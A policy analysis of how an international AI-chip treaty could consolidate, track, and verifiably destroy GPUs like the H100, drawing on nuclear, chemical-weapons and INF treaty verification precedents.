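Under Scher and colleagues' plan, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually become monitored facilities once technicians had installed cameras, seals and other security equipment. Chips in clusters below 1,000 would have to move to another site. The appendix sets no default for clusters in between. Chips would also have to leave any larger site that inspectors couldn't secure.

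Moving an older cluster is tedious but ordinary work. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. Technicians would have to copy the owner's data, shut the servers down, label and disconnect the cables, lift the machines out of their racks and pack them so that vibration didn't loosen or crack anything. At the new site they would reverse these steps and test each connection, because one bad cable can slow a whole cluster. Some chips would presumably break on the way, and inspectors would have to keep counting the broken chips until they had certified that those chips were destroyed.

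Newer systems are harder to move. A single rack of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws around 120 kilowatts and is liquid-cooled. Movers would have to drain it, and the receiving hall would need coolant pipes, a strong enough floor and a lot of power in one spot. Many older server rooms have none of these. A site chosen under a treaty could therefore have enough total power and still be unable to accept the racks.

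### An example: 100,000 chips from 500 small sites

Suppose investigators find 100,000 H100s at 500 sites, each with 200 chips in 25 servers. Every site is small enough that the MIRI plan would move its chips. The treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give the government 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate the chips.

Transport is the easy part. The 12,500 servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or a little over 3 tonnes per site, which a single truck can carry. Five hundred truck journeys in four months is not unusual, even with an inspector on each.

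The labor needed depends on how fast the teams work, which Scher and colleagues don't estimate. A fairly cautious assumption is that a team of technicians and inspectors needs five days to count, disconnect and pack the chips at each site and another five to install them at the new one. The job then takes 5,000 team-days. If work started on day 10 and investigators found sites at a steady rate, about 45 teams could finish by day 120. If they didn't find the sites until day 100, the appendix's target date for clusters of this size, the government would need 250 teams working at once for the last 20 days. A large country could still do this if it had trained the teams beforehand.

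Finding room for the chips could take much longer. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they need 130 megawatts, about three-quarters of the power available to the computing equipment at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that new large data centers take several years to build, so only existing capacity can help within 120 days. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare receiving sites before the treaty takes effect, but someone would have to be willing to leave 130 megawatts idle during the negotiations.

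A ban on large training runs might free some space, because a company that could no longer train new models might have spare chips it could switch off. But it might equally want to use all its chips to serve customers, and then it would have to give up its own newer hardware to house someone else's old servers.

Taking 100,000 chips into custody within the 120-day deadline therefore looks achievable, but having them running again by then looks doubtful. Teams could bring the servers to a guarded warehouse by day 120 and leave them switched off until a data center had room. This would meet the treaty's security goal, but owners could be without their computers for months or years. A hospital in that position would not have what the drafters describe, which is small owners using their chips over the internet.

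The problem grows with the number of small clusters. If 5% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents had to move, that would be 2.5 million, 25 times as many as in the example. They would be spread across 12,500 sites of the same size, and more than 1,100 teams would have to work for 110 days. If all the hardware were as old as the H100, it would need about 3.3 gigawatts, more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and New Carlisle uses together.

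Newer hardware would need less power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a single national training run using 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, assuming chips keep getting more efficient. That is about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, less than half of what an H100 draws. At that rate, the 2.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 0.7 gigawatts.

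Given the same efficiency gap, a government might save money by storing a cluster of 200 old chips, instead of reinstalling it in a crowded data center, and giving the owner an equal amount of computing time on newer machines that use less power. Scher and colleagues would already let governments buy chips outright instead of housing them for their owners. Exchanging chips for computing time would work best for owners who only want the computing capacity, and it would need spare capacity on the newer machines, which has been scarce.

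### Staged deadlines

Scher and colleagues' appendix sets four deadlines instead of one. Governments would begin monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would have two years. Governments would have started moving chips by day 100, with foreign inspectors accompanying every major transfer.

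These dates closely match the time each cluster would need to exceed the treaty's training limit, which is about 12 days for 1,000 H100s, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16. An owner who started a forbidden run on the day the treaty took effect would therefore be found just before finishing it. The match fails for the largest clusters, because 100,000 chips would exceed the limit in less than three hours. Inspectors would have to be on site at clusters of that size when the treaty took effect, so the plan would send staff to the major data centers on the first day.

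An owner could exploit this schedule by splitting up a cluster. Dividing 1,000 chips among ten buildings would move the deadline for finding them from day 10 to day 100. If the owner later reconnected them at a hidden site, they could again finish a forbidden training run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by requiring owners to report all covered clusters from the first day, even though they don't expect officials to find the smallest ones until much later. An owner who split up a cluster would then have to lie about it immediately, and the original sales records might expose the lie.

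A longer schedule would help dishonest private owners more than a dishonest government. The Plan A estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, since it would know from the negotiations that a deal was coming. Such a government would have moved its chips before the first deadline, whether the last one fell on day 120 or two years later. Private owners would know less in advance and would have more use for the extra time, but few of them could hide enough chips to train a dangerous model.

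The notes to If Anyone Builds It defend consolidating chips in stages by citing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal because they were so difficult to detect. The comparison supports putting off the search for small clusters, but a state that tested underground did not violate the treaty and so gave no one grounds for suspicion. Clusters of 16 to 100 chips would be illegal outside monitored sites from the start or soon after, so any cluster found late would raise the question of whether its owner had hidden it.

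The MIRI researchers themselves expect the smallest clusters to take two years to find, so almost every government would miss a single 120-day deadline, including the honest ones. Inspectors would have trouble telling a slow country from a cheating one. Separate dates for declaring, guarding and moving chips would make it easier to tell them apart. A government could be expected to declare every chip in its records on the first day, put large sites under guard within days, and move small clusters as receiving sites got enough electricity to run them.

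## Tracking chips in transit and in storage

When a truck brings a cluster to a monitored site, inspectors there need to confirm that its chips are the ones their colleagues counted before departure. In nuclear disarmament, the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* divides the same problem for warheads into "device authentication", which confirms that an object is what its owner declared, and "chain of custody", which confirms that an object seen later came from the one seen first.

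Unlike warheads, H100 chips are interchangeable. A government that secretly swapped a declared H100 for an undeclared one would gain no computing capacity, since it would give up one chip for each chip it took. It could gain by handing over fake or dead chips, or by showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. Inspectors can catch fakes by testing whether the chips work, but to catch double counting they have to tell individual H100s apart.

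### One transfer from start to finish

Article V, paragraph 6 of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers any movement of AI chips, whether within a country or abroad. If a university had to move 200 H100s in 25 servers, for example, its government would have to notify the treaty's technical body at least 14 days in advance. The body must approve the transfer beforehand, and inspectors must have the chance to observe it. If the chips cross a border, both governments also coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a government may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, after which the body checks that the transfer happened as reported. That exception is sensible if a building is flooding, but a government could abuse it to move chips unobserved.

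The draft doesn't prescribe every step in between. Borrowing from nuclear practice, inspectors would probably start with the register of clusters, which lists the chips' type, quantity, location and, where available, serial numbers. They would scan the serial number on every server and chip and check it against the register and the manufacturer's sales records.

Next they would authenticate the chips, preferably while the servers were still in their racks with power and cooling. Each chip would run a short test of its speed and memory and answer a cryptographic challenge. The technicians would then shut the servers down and remove the storage drives, which the university could transport itself. An H100's own memory loses its contents without power, so the inspectors could take custody of the chips without also taking the owner's data.

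The technicians would pack one server to a crate, and the inspectors would seal and photograph each crate. An inspector would accompany the truck and record every stop and handover. At the receiving site, inspectors would compare the seals with the photographs before anyone opened a crate, then repeat the tests on all the chips or a sample.

Finally, they would reconcile the two lists. If 200 chips left and 197 worked on arrival, they would need to find three broken ones. The technical body would then move all 200 entries to the new site. It would have to do this immediately, because governments update the register only every 90 days, and a dishonest government could present the same chips at both addresses between updates.

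### What the checks prove

Checking serial numbers is the cheapest way to verify chips. If the manufacturer never issued a number, or if the same number turns up at two sites, something is wrong. But a matching number is only weak evidence that a chip is the one on record, because labels are easy to forge.

A cryptographic key is harder to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Replaying an earlier signature won't work, because the number is new each time. But a dummy could pass the number over a network to the real chip somewhere else, so the inspectors would have to cut all outside connections during the test. A stolen key would defeat this test, as it would defeat the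 remote location checks that Scher and Thiergart describe. Inspectors could partly guard against stolen keys by also making the chip do a long calculation at an H100's full speed, which a cheap device holding a stolen key couldn't do.

A physical fingerprint is a random feature left by manufacturing, such as the microscopic texture of a chip's package. Inspectors would record it at the first count and check the chip against that record later. A match shows that the chip is the same one, even if it no longer works. It doesn't show that the chip was genuine at the first count, so inspectors would have to test it then. On many servers they would also have to remove a heat sink to see the package's surface.

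Tamper-indicating seals have the longest record of use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, has used metal seals since the 1960s. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, an inspector threads a wire around the item and closes the wire inside a small metal base and cap with unique markings on their inner surfaces. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire, cuts it and takes the seal to Vienna, where the agency verifies it. The IAEA has since developed a seal with etched patterns, which inspectors can verify on the spot with a handheld reader. This would suit a busy loading dock much better. A third type uses a fiber-optic cable. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, and light shone through the rest makes a pattern that inspectors photograph and compare later, according to the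 IAEA.

An intact wire seal is good evidence that nobody opened the crate at the point where the wire closes it. The seal doesn't show what was in the crate when it was applied, and someone who can remove the bottom can reach the contents without breaking the seal.

Cameras can monitor a storeroom between inspectors' visits. They can show that nobody entered or carried out a crate, provided they kept running and nobody replaced the footage. The IAEA protects its cameras with seals. Inspectors can also search everything that leaves a building, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants. Chips are harder to detect than missiles, which are too big to hide in a car, or plutonium, which gives off detectable radiation. An H100 module fits in a backpack and emits nothing when it is off, so guards would have to open bags and X-ray boxes.

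All this takes a lot of work. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras worldwide. Moving 100,000 H100s in crates of eight, with one seal per crate, would take 12,500 seals, nearly half the agency's 2023 total. Moving 2.5 million would take 12 times the 2023 total.

### How many crates to open

Inspectors at the receiving site could save time by opening a random sample of crates. If 1% of the crates contain fakes, the probability that *n* randomly chosen crates contain none is about 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence of finding at least one fake, that probability must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or just over 298. Inspectors would therefore need to open 299 crates.

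A smaller shipment needs a smaller sample, because the inspectors don't put opened crates back in the pool. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, give the formula that the IAEA uses for this:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of bad ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 1,000 crates with 10 bad ones and β = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 259. Lee and colleagues point out that the formula slightly overestimates. The exact figure, 258, appears in IPPC's *ISPM 31* (2008), an international standard for checking plant shipments for pests. The table uses the standard's sample sizes and assumes eight H100s to a crate. The last column assumes that the missing chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed.

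| Crates shipped | Crates to open | H100s missing if 1% of crates are swapped | Time for these to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 8 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 258 | 80 | 146 days |
| 10,000 | 294 | 800 | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 298 | 8,000 | 1.5 days |

The sample needed to detect a 1% loss hardly grows once a shipment passes a few thousand crates, but 1% of a large shipment is a lot of chips. Under a treaty with the MIRI draft's limits, inspectors would need to look for a fixed number of missing chips instead of a percentage. Three crates hold 24 H100s, which is the smallest number of full crates above the draft's limit of 16 chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three bad crates, inspectors would have to open about 63% of the shipment, however large it was.

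Testing every chip is realistic when the chips are going back into service, because a program could challenge each one once technicians had reconnected the servers. Sampling makes more sense for chips going into monitored storage, where nobody plans to switch them on.

The inspectors would have to choose the crates themselves, from the whole shipment, after the owner could no longer rearrange them. If they checked only a few trucks to save time, a cheat could put all the fakes on another truck. The calculation also assumes that the test always recognizes a bad crate. If a cheat replaced only one chip in each swapped crate, and the inspectors tested one in eight chips from each crate they opened, they would need to open about eight times as many crates. If they checked only the labels, and the cheat had copied those well, even checking every crate would not reveal the fakes.

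Inspectors could return to chips in storage and take new samples. If 1% of the crates in a large warehouse had been swapped, opening 30 crates a month would give inspectors a 97% chance of finding a swapped crate within a year. Sampling alone would be too slow, since training on 800 missing chips could exceed the draft's limit in about two weeks. The seals and cameras would have to provide the quick warning.

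### What warhead exercises found

Several governments have rehearsed this kind of tracking with mock nuclear warheads, but nobody has tried it with AI chips under a treaty. In June 2009, British specialists played inspectors at a pretend weapons laboratory in Norway, and Norwegians played the hosts. Over several days, the hosts dismantled a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so that no weapons secrets could leak. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the inspectors coated each seal with glitter in adhesive, photographed it and later flipped between photographs on a screen to spot any change. To check whether a closed container held the declared material, they used a detector that showed only a green or red light.

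The detector worked all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the whole process. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal satisfactorily. This matters for chips because sealing a truck would be easier than sealing hundreds of crates inside it. Applying and checking the seals took a long time. The hosts also had too few staff to watch everyone, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors described the hosts' cooperation as exemplary, so the exercise showed more about whether the procedures were workable than about whether they would stop a determined cheat.

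The most serious gap was that no measurement could prove the object was the declared bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. It should be much easier to solve for chips. Inspectors can't look inside a warhead, because its design is secret, but anyone can buy an H100, measure how fast it runs and take it apart.

A second exercise took place in December 2010 at a real British nuclear weapons site. The roles were reversed, and the hosts were told to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that it went considerably worse than the first. The hosts would not share building plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or how someone might smuggle material out. Packing crates for chips need not be secret, but a data center's layout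 may be, and inspectors need to know where every exit is to monitor them all. The two governments concluded that the parties should discuss the facilities at length before any inspection and would probably need several visits to develop the procedures. That would be hard to fit into the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for consolidation unless the work began before the treaty took effect.

The United States and the United Kingdom ran a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which two fictional countries negotiated which measuring and custody equipment to use, according to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the monitoring side expected to authenticate the equipment without justifying its decisions. The hosts expected an equal say, partly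 because a mishandled check could wrongly make them look like violators. Each side grew suspicious of the other. If two close allies had this trouble, American and Chinese officials would surely argue about whose device may read a chip's secret key.

The most ambitious of these projects was the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The negotiators decided that a detector would check agreed properties, such as whether a container held at least a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and report only pass or fail. They chose not to try to prove that an object came from a warhead. At plants that converted the material to civilian use, inspectors would monitor everything crossing the perimeter and go inside once a year to look for hidden stockpiles or undeclared openings. According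 to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the plants would also have had to follow mutually agreed architectural plans, an advantage that inspectors at existing data centers wouldn't have.

The initiative also used 1% as an informal reference for sample sizes, reasoning that a breakout with about that share of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. That standard would be much too lax for the MIRI draft, since 1% of the world's AI chips is far more than the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, quotes its final report as finding no technical problem that would stop the agency from doing the job. But the Bush and Putin administrations lost interest and the system was never used, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

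### Repairs and spare parts

Warheads mostly stay in place, but data centers constantly replace parts. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, technicians would remove about 14 a day. Under the 14-day notice rule, about 190 dead chips would be waiting for permission to leave at any time, and replacements would have to arrive as fast as chips failed. The technical body could reduce the paperwork by approving a regular weekly shipment and letting each site keep a caged stock of spares that inspectors had already counted.

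Nuclear waste storage poses a similar problem. Sweden's planned repository would receive sealed casks almost daily for decades, and *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* warns that having inspectors handle every seal would overburden the IAEA. The agency sometimes lets a plant's own staff apply seals or remove them, but not both. Similarly, data center technicians could seal a box of dead chips and inspectors at the repair shop could open it. This would require permanent inspectors at the repair shop, but perhaps not at the data centers.

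Repairs also give a government that wants to cheat a good excuse for moving chips. It could declare working chips broken, send dead ones in their place and keep the originals. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by counting broken chips as working ones and by banning the salvage or resale of their parts without permission. Inspectors would still have to identify each chip, and a dead chip can't sign a challenge or run a speed test. They would have to rely on its serial number and a physical fingerprint, which is possible only if someone recorded the fingerprint before the chip failed. For new chips, this could happen at the factory, since the draft would have inspectors track them from production until installation.

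If 1% of the dead chips leaving the site in the example were substitutes, 50 working chips would go missing in a year, about three times the number the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. So inspectors would have to check every returned chip, which a small resident team could probably do at 14 a day.

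## Destroying a chip and proving that it cannot be restored

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken and surplus chips as working ones and restricts the salvage of their parts. Under Article V, paragraph 7, a state that wants to remove such a chip from the treaty's register must destroy it under oversight, by a method the technical body has approved, and send the body a destruction certificate. The paragraph also accepts making the chip permanently inoperable. The draft leaves the details to a technical annex that nobody has written.

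Counting a broken chip as a working one is reasonable because workshops routinely repair these chips. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), about a dozen small Chinese companies were fixing H100s, A100s and other NVIDIA chips. One handled up to 500 a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Much of the work is repairing fans, tracing faults in the circuit board or memory, and replacing parts, so a chip that won't switch on may still have an undamaged processor.

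Surplus chips are useful too. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) built a cluster of 128 GPUs entirely from second-hand components and ran it for a year. It cost $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a system with eight of NVIDIA's B200s. The old chips used much more energy to generate the same amount of text, so the cluster made economic sense only where electricity was cheap. A government running a secret project would probably be willing to pay for the extra electricity.

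### What is inside a module

An H100 module is a circuit board, about 16 by 8 centimeters according to *Towards Green AI* (2024), with a heat sink on top. The processor is a single piece of silicon of about 8 square centimeters, called the logic die. Beside it are five stacks of thin memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, which together hold 80 gigabytes. The die and the stacks sit on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that carries data between them. This whole assembly, called the package, is soldered to the board, which also holds the circuits that power it.

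A workshop can remove a package from its board much more easily than it can take the package apart. *Occamy* (2025) gives dimensions for a research chip with a similar construction. The copper pillars that join its silicon parts to the interposer are 15 micrometers wide, thinner than most human hairs, while the solder joints between the interposer and the board are 650 micrometers apart.

Destroying only the board would therefore accomplish little. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators* describes manufacturers that desolder the processor and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards and mount them on server boards. In Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB*, a technician does the same by hand and doubles the card's memory with chips from defective cards. An H100's memory is inside the package, so a workshop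 would need to move only one large part, though it would also need a suitable board.

Leaving the memory intact could be a worse mistake, because China is short of it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the computing capacity it produces could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. One million H100s contain 5 million stacks. By number alone, those would supply about 600,000 more Ascend chips, if Huawei could adapt its design to a different generation of memory.

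It is less clear how many stacks would survive removal. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese companies already recover memory by desoldering it from packages that exporters ship with a cheap processor inside. They suspect that these packages use weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy, and NVIDIA has no reason to use such solder. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, extracted a memory stack from an NVIDIA B300 for *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, but it didn't need the stack to work afterwards. The incentive to try is growing anyway, because the price of ordinary memory tripled in 18 months, according to Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026).

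A surviving logic die would need new memory and probably a new interposer. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) models factory assembly and implies that about 89% of its baseline GPU's packages work. Salvagers handling used dies would surely do worse. But a government that recovered 100,000 dies and ruined 80% of them during reassembly would still have 20,000 chips.

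The annex should therefore require the destruction of the logic die and every memory stack. *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026) distinguishes material recycling, which destroys the organization of a chip's circuits to recover the material, from refurbishing and repurposing, which preserve that organization. For a treaty, a chip is beyond restoration once the organization is gone, even if all its silicon and copper remain. Boards and heat sinks could go to ordinary recyclers after inspectors had checked that no packages were attached.

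### Disabling, crushing, shredding and burning

Electrical disabling would be the quickest method, since technicians might not have to open the server. They could apply too high a voltage or burn out tiny fuses inside the chip that it needs to start. However, an inspector would learn only that the chip no longer ran, and repair shops routinely fix chips in that state. Too much voltage may destroy a cheap part on the board before it reaches the processor. Fuses inside the die are harder to repair, but a foreign inspector would have to trust the manufacturer's account of what they do, and burning them would leave the memory unharmed. Erasing the chip's control software would be weaker still, because someone could reinstall it.

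Crushing a package in a hydraulic press takes seconds and cracks the brittle silicon. Drilling is also quick, but a hole through the middle of the package could miss the memory stacks at the sides. Inspectors could check a crushed package with X-rays and could usually still recognize what it had been.

A shredder's usefulness depends on the size of the pieces. A memory stack is only about a centimeter across, so a machine that cut electronics into pieces several centimeters wide could leave some stacks whole. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state storage to be reduced to particles of about 2 millimeters, because even a fragment of a memory chip may hold readable secrets. At that size, an H100's logic die would become about 200 fragments, each cut off from the power and data connections it needs. A treaty would only need to ensure that the chip stops working, so its limit could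 perhaps be 5 millimeters.

Burning also works if the furnace gets hot enough. Chipmakers generally keep finished wiring below about 400°C to avoid damaging it, and waste incinerators typically run above 800°C. But solder melts at a little over 200°C, so a furnace switched off early could free the packages from their boards undamaged. Inspectors would therefore need their own temperature sensors. The operator would also need filters, since accelerators may contain lead, cadmium and mercury, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

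| Method | Time | Cost | Residue | Chance of restoring the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical disabling | Seconds to minutes per module | Very low | Complete module | Considerable, especially for the memory |
| Crushing or drilling | Seconds per module | Low | Recognizable, broken package | Low for the parts that broke |
| Shredding to 2 mm | Under a minute per module | Moderate | Mixed fragments | Practically none |
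| Incineration | Hours per batch | Highest, because of fuel and filters | Ash and melted metal | Practically none if the furnace got hot enough |

These ratings are engineering judgments, because no government has tried the methods on AI chips under a treaty. Fine shredding looks like the best choice for the packages because it is fast and hard to reverse, and inspectors can confirm the result by sieving the pieces. A smelter could then recover the copper and gold from the fragments.

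### Identifying the chip before it becomes residue

Once a package is in 2-millimeter pieces, it is difficult to tell whether it was a working H100, one that had already failed or a dummy. Inspectors must therefore authenticate each chip before its destruction, with the tests and fingerprints they use for transfers, and keep it in sight until it enters the machine. An error at this point would be unusually serious because inspectors stop checking on a chip once it is certified as destroyed, whereas they may notice a broken warehouse seal on their next visit.

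Negotiators would also have to decide whether broken chips count toward a required cut. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 are broken, and must destroy half. It could hand in the broken ones and 45,000 working ones, keeping 50,000 of its 95,000 working chips, or 53%. That share would be higher for a country that had saved up several years of failed chips. A treaty could avoid this by counting only chips that passed a performance test toward the cut, while still requiring the certified destruction of those that failed.

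Weighing the residue would show whether a large amount of material was missing, but it would be a poor way to check for missing dies and memory stacks. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, estimates how much copper, silicon and other material from NVIDIA A100 cards its training runs used up. Its figures imply that the cards contain about 100 times as much copper as silicon by weight. Someone could remove every die and memory stack from a batch of these cards and reduce its weight by only about 1%, which inspectors might attribute to dust left in the machine. Weighing would be more informative if technicians removed the heat sinks and boards and destroyed the packages separately.

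Chemical sampling has similar limits. An X-ray fluorescence instrument irradiates a sample and identifies its elements from the X-rays they give off. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) used one on a memory stack and estimated that it was 80% silicon, 10% copper, 3% tin and 0.2% gold. According to the paper, the method isn't quantitative, because signals from deeper layers are weaker. Grinding and mixing the residue would reduce that problem, but someone cheating could still put the right metals into a dummy.

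Inspectors could also check fragments under a microscope for circuit patterns, which blank silicon lacks. Finding some blank pieces wouldn't prove fraud, because a real H100 has a non-working spacer where a sixth memory stack would fit. A more convincing check would be to pull out a few modules at random just before destruction and send them to a laboratory that both sides trust. TechInsights examined the H100's memory stack with X-rays and electron microscopes, cut through it and removed its layers one by one. A dummy good enough to pass that examination would be nearly as hard to make as a real chip.

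The destruction certificate would then link the chip on the register to the residue in the bin. It should give the chip's serial number and authentication results; the date, place and method of destruction; the batch number; the weight, largest particle size and destination of the residue; and a reference to the video recording. Officials from the host country and the inspecting country should both sign it. The technical body could then delete the chip from the register, and auditors could later compare the certificates with the manufacturer's sales records. Two certificates for the same serial number would mean that at least one was false.

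### How long one million chips would take

One million H100s in eight-chip servers would fill 125,000 servers weighing about 16,000 tonnes. The recycling industry could easily handle that much. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) puts the world's electronic waste in 2022 at 62 million tonnes, of which 22.3% was documented as collected and recycled. The servers would be about 0.1% of that recycled amount. Proving which chips were destroyed would take longer than destroying them.

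Suppose a destruction site works 16 hours a day and can power 16 servers at a time, which takes about 170 kilowatts including cooling. If each server needs two hours for connection, testing and disconnection, the site can authenticate 64 chips an hour, or about 1,000 a day. Eight technicians per shift could remove the modules if each took an hour per server. A shredder that accepted one package every 30 seconds could process 120 an hour, so it would be idle almost half the time.

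At this rate, one million chips would take 1,000 site-days. A factory repurposing gaming cards worked more slowly, converting more than 4,000 into AI accelerators in a month, or about 160 per working day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. Conversion is more delicate than destruction because the parts must still work afterward, but the factory didn't have foreign inspectors watching every step.

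| Assumption | Chips per site per day | Working days with 10 sites | Working days with 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour test | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Eight-hour test | 250 | 400 | 80 |
| Pace of the card factory | 160 | 625 | 125 |

Labor would cost little compared with the chips. If each shift had 20 people, including six inspectors, the two-hour case would need about a third of an hour of work per chip. At $100 an hour, that is $32 a chip, or $32 million for a million chips, which cost about $34 billion new. Machines and buildings would add to the cost, but testing chips in their original racks would save some labor if inspectors could guard the chips all the way to the shredder.

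The harder problem is keeping up with production if a treaty doesn't limit it. Ten sites destroying H100s at the fastest rate in the table would remove about 250,000 a month, roughly a tenth of what factories would add at the pace projected for 2026. Destroying newer chips would narrow the gap because each has more capacity.

### Evidence from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a precedent for supervising destruction over many years. It defines destruction as an essentially irreversible process and lets each state choose its method, but forbids dumping chemicals in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. Inspectors from the treaty's organization confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons, and then confirm that the plant has destroyed them. They are continuously present while the plant is running.

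Chips need a similar arrangement, because a site processing 1,000 a day might have several days' supply waiting. Three thousand H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about four days. Inspectors would have to guard the storage area as closely as the shredder, and most of the chips stored there should be kept without power.

The convention also requires each state to submit a detailed plan before each year's destruction, report the results afterwards, and certify within 30 days of finishing that it has destroyed all its chemical weapons. A chip treaty could use the same schedule alongside certificates for individual chips, so that inspectors would notice early if a country fell behind its plan. The convention covers factories too. Scher and colleagues note that states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most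 of them.

Destruction certificates cover only what a state has declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by early 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. A country could likewise have accurate certificates for every chip it declared destroyed and still keep a warehouse of chips it never registered.

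Large states also missed the convention's deadlines. They had ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States had destroyed about 90% by the extended deadline but needed until July 2023 for the rest, partly because opposition to incineration led it to build plants that used other methods at its last two depots, in Colorado and Kentucky. Chips are much safer to handle than nerve agents, and shredders are much simpler than chemical plants, so delays of that length seem unlikely. But the 100-day estimate for a million chips assumes ten equipped sites with permits and trained inspectors on the first day. A treaty could limit the harm from delays by setting an earlier deadline for switching the chips off and sealing them, so that they would be out of use even if shredding ran late.

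## Missiles and tanks destroyed under the INF and CFE treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed these missiles in three years, whereas the United States and Russia later took decades to destroy their chemical weapons. In 1990, 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which let each of the two Cold War alliances keep tens of thousands of tanks and guns but required them to give up the rest. Both treaties relied on foreign inspectors to watch the destruction, so they are close precedents for a treaty that destroys surplus chips.

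### Destroying the missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union each declared its missiles, launchers and sites in a memorandum attached to the INF Treaty, and updated its list when the treaty took effect on June 1, 1988. The totals were 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones, according to *INF Elimination Inspections*, a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors then had 60 days to check the lists. In that time, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to another part of the same history.

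Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles and three years for the others. It could choose the dates, but it had to give 30 days' notice and could destroy nothing unless inspectors were present. Just before the work started, an inspector confirmed the type and number of the missiles and could look inside their launch canisters. After each elimination, an official from each side signed a record of what was destroyed. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American agency, led the team at an early elimination at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test range. He recalls in *The INF Treaty* that the Soviets gave his inspectors complete access during the preliminary inspection.

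The INF treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the permitted methods. Technicians could blow up or burn the stages of a ballistic missile, and then had to crush, burn or blow up any motor parts that survived. They sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They had to cut up launching equipment at places other than assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. Under the same principle, desoldering a chip would not count as destroying it. The rules for an SS-20 launcher were milder. Technicians had to remove the launching gear and cut at least 78 centimeters off the back of the chassis, but most of the heavy truck remained.

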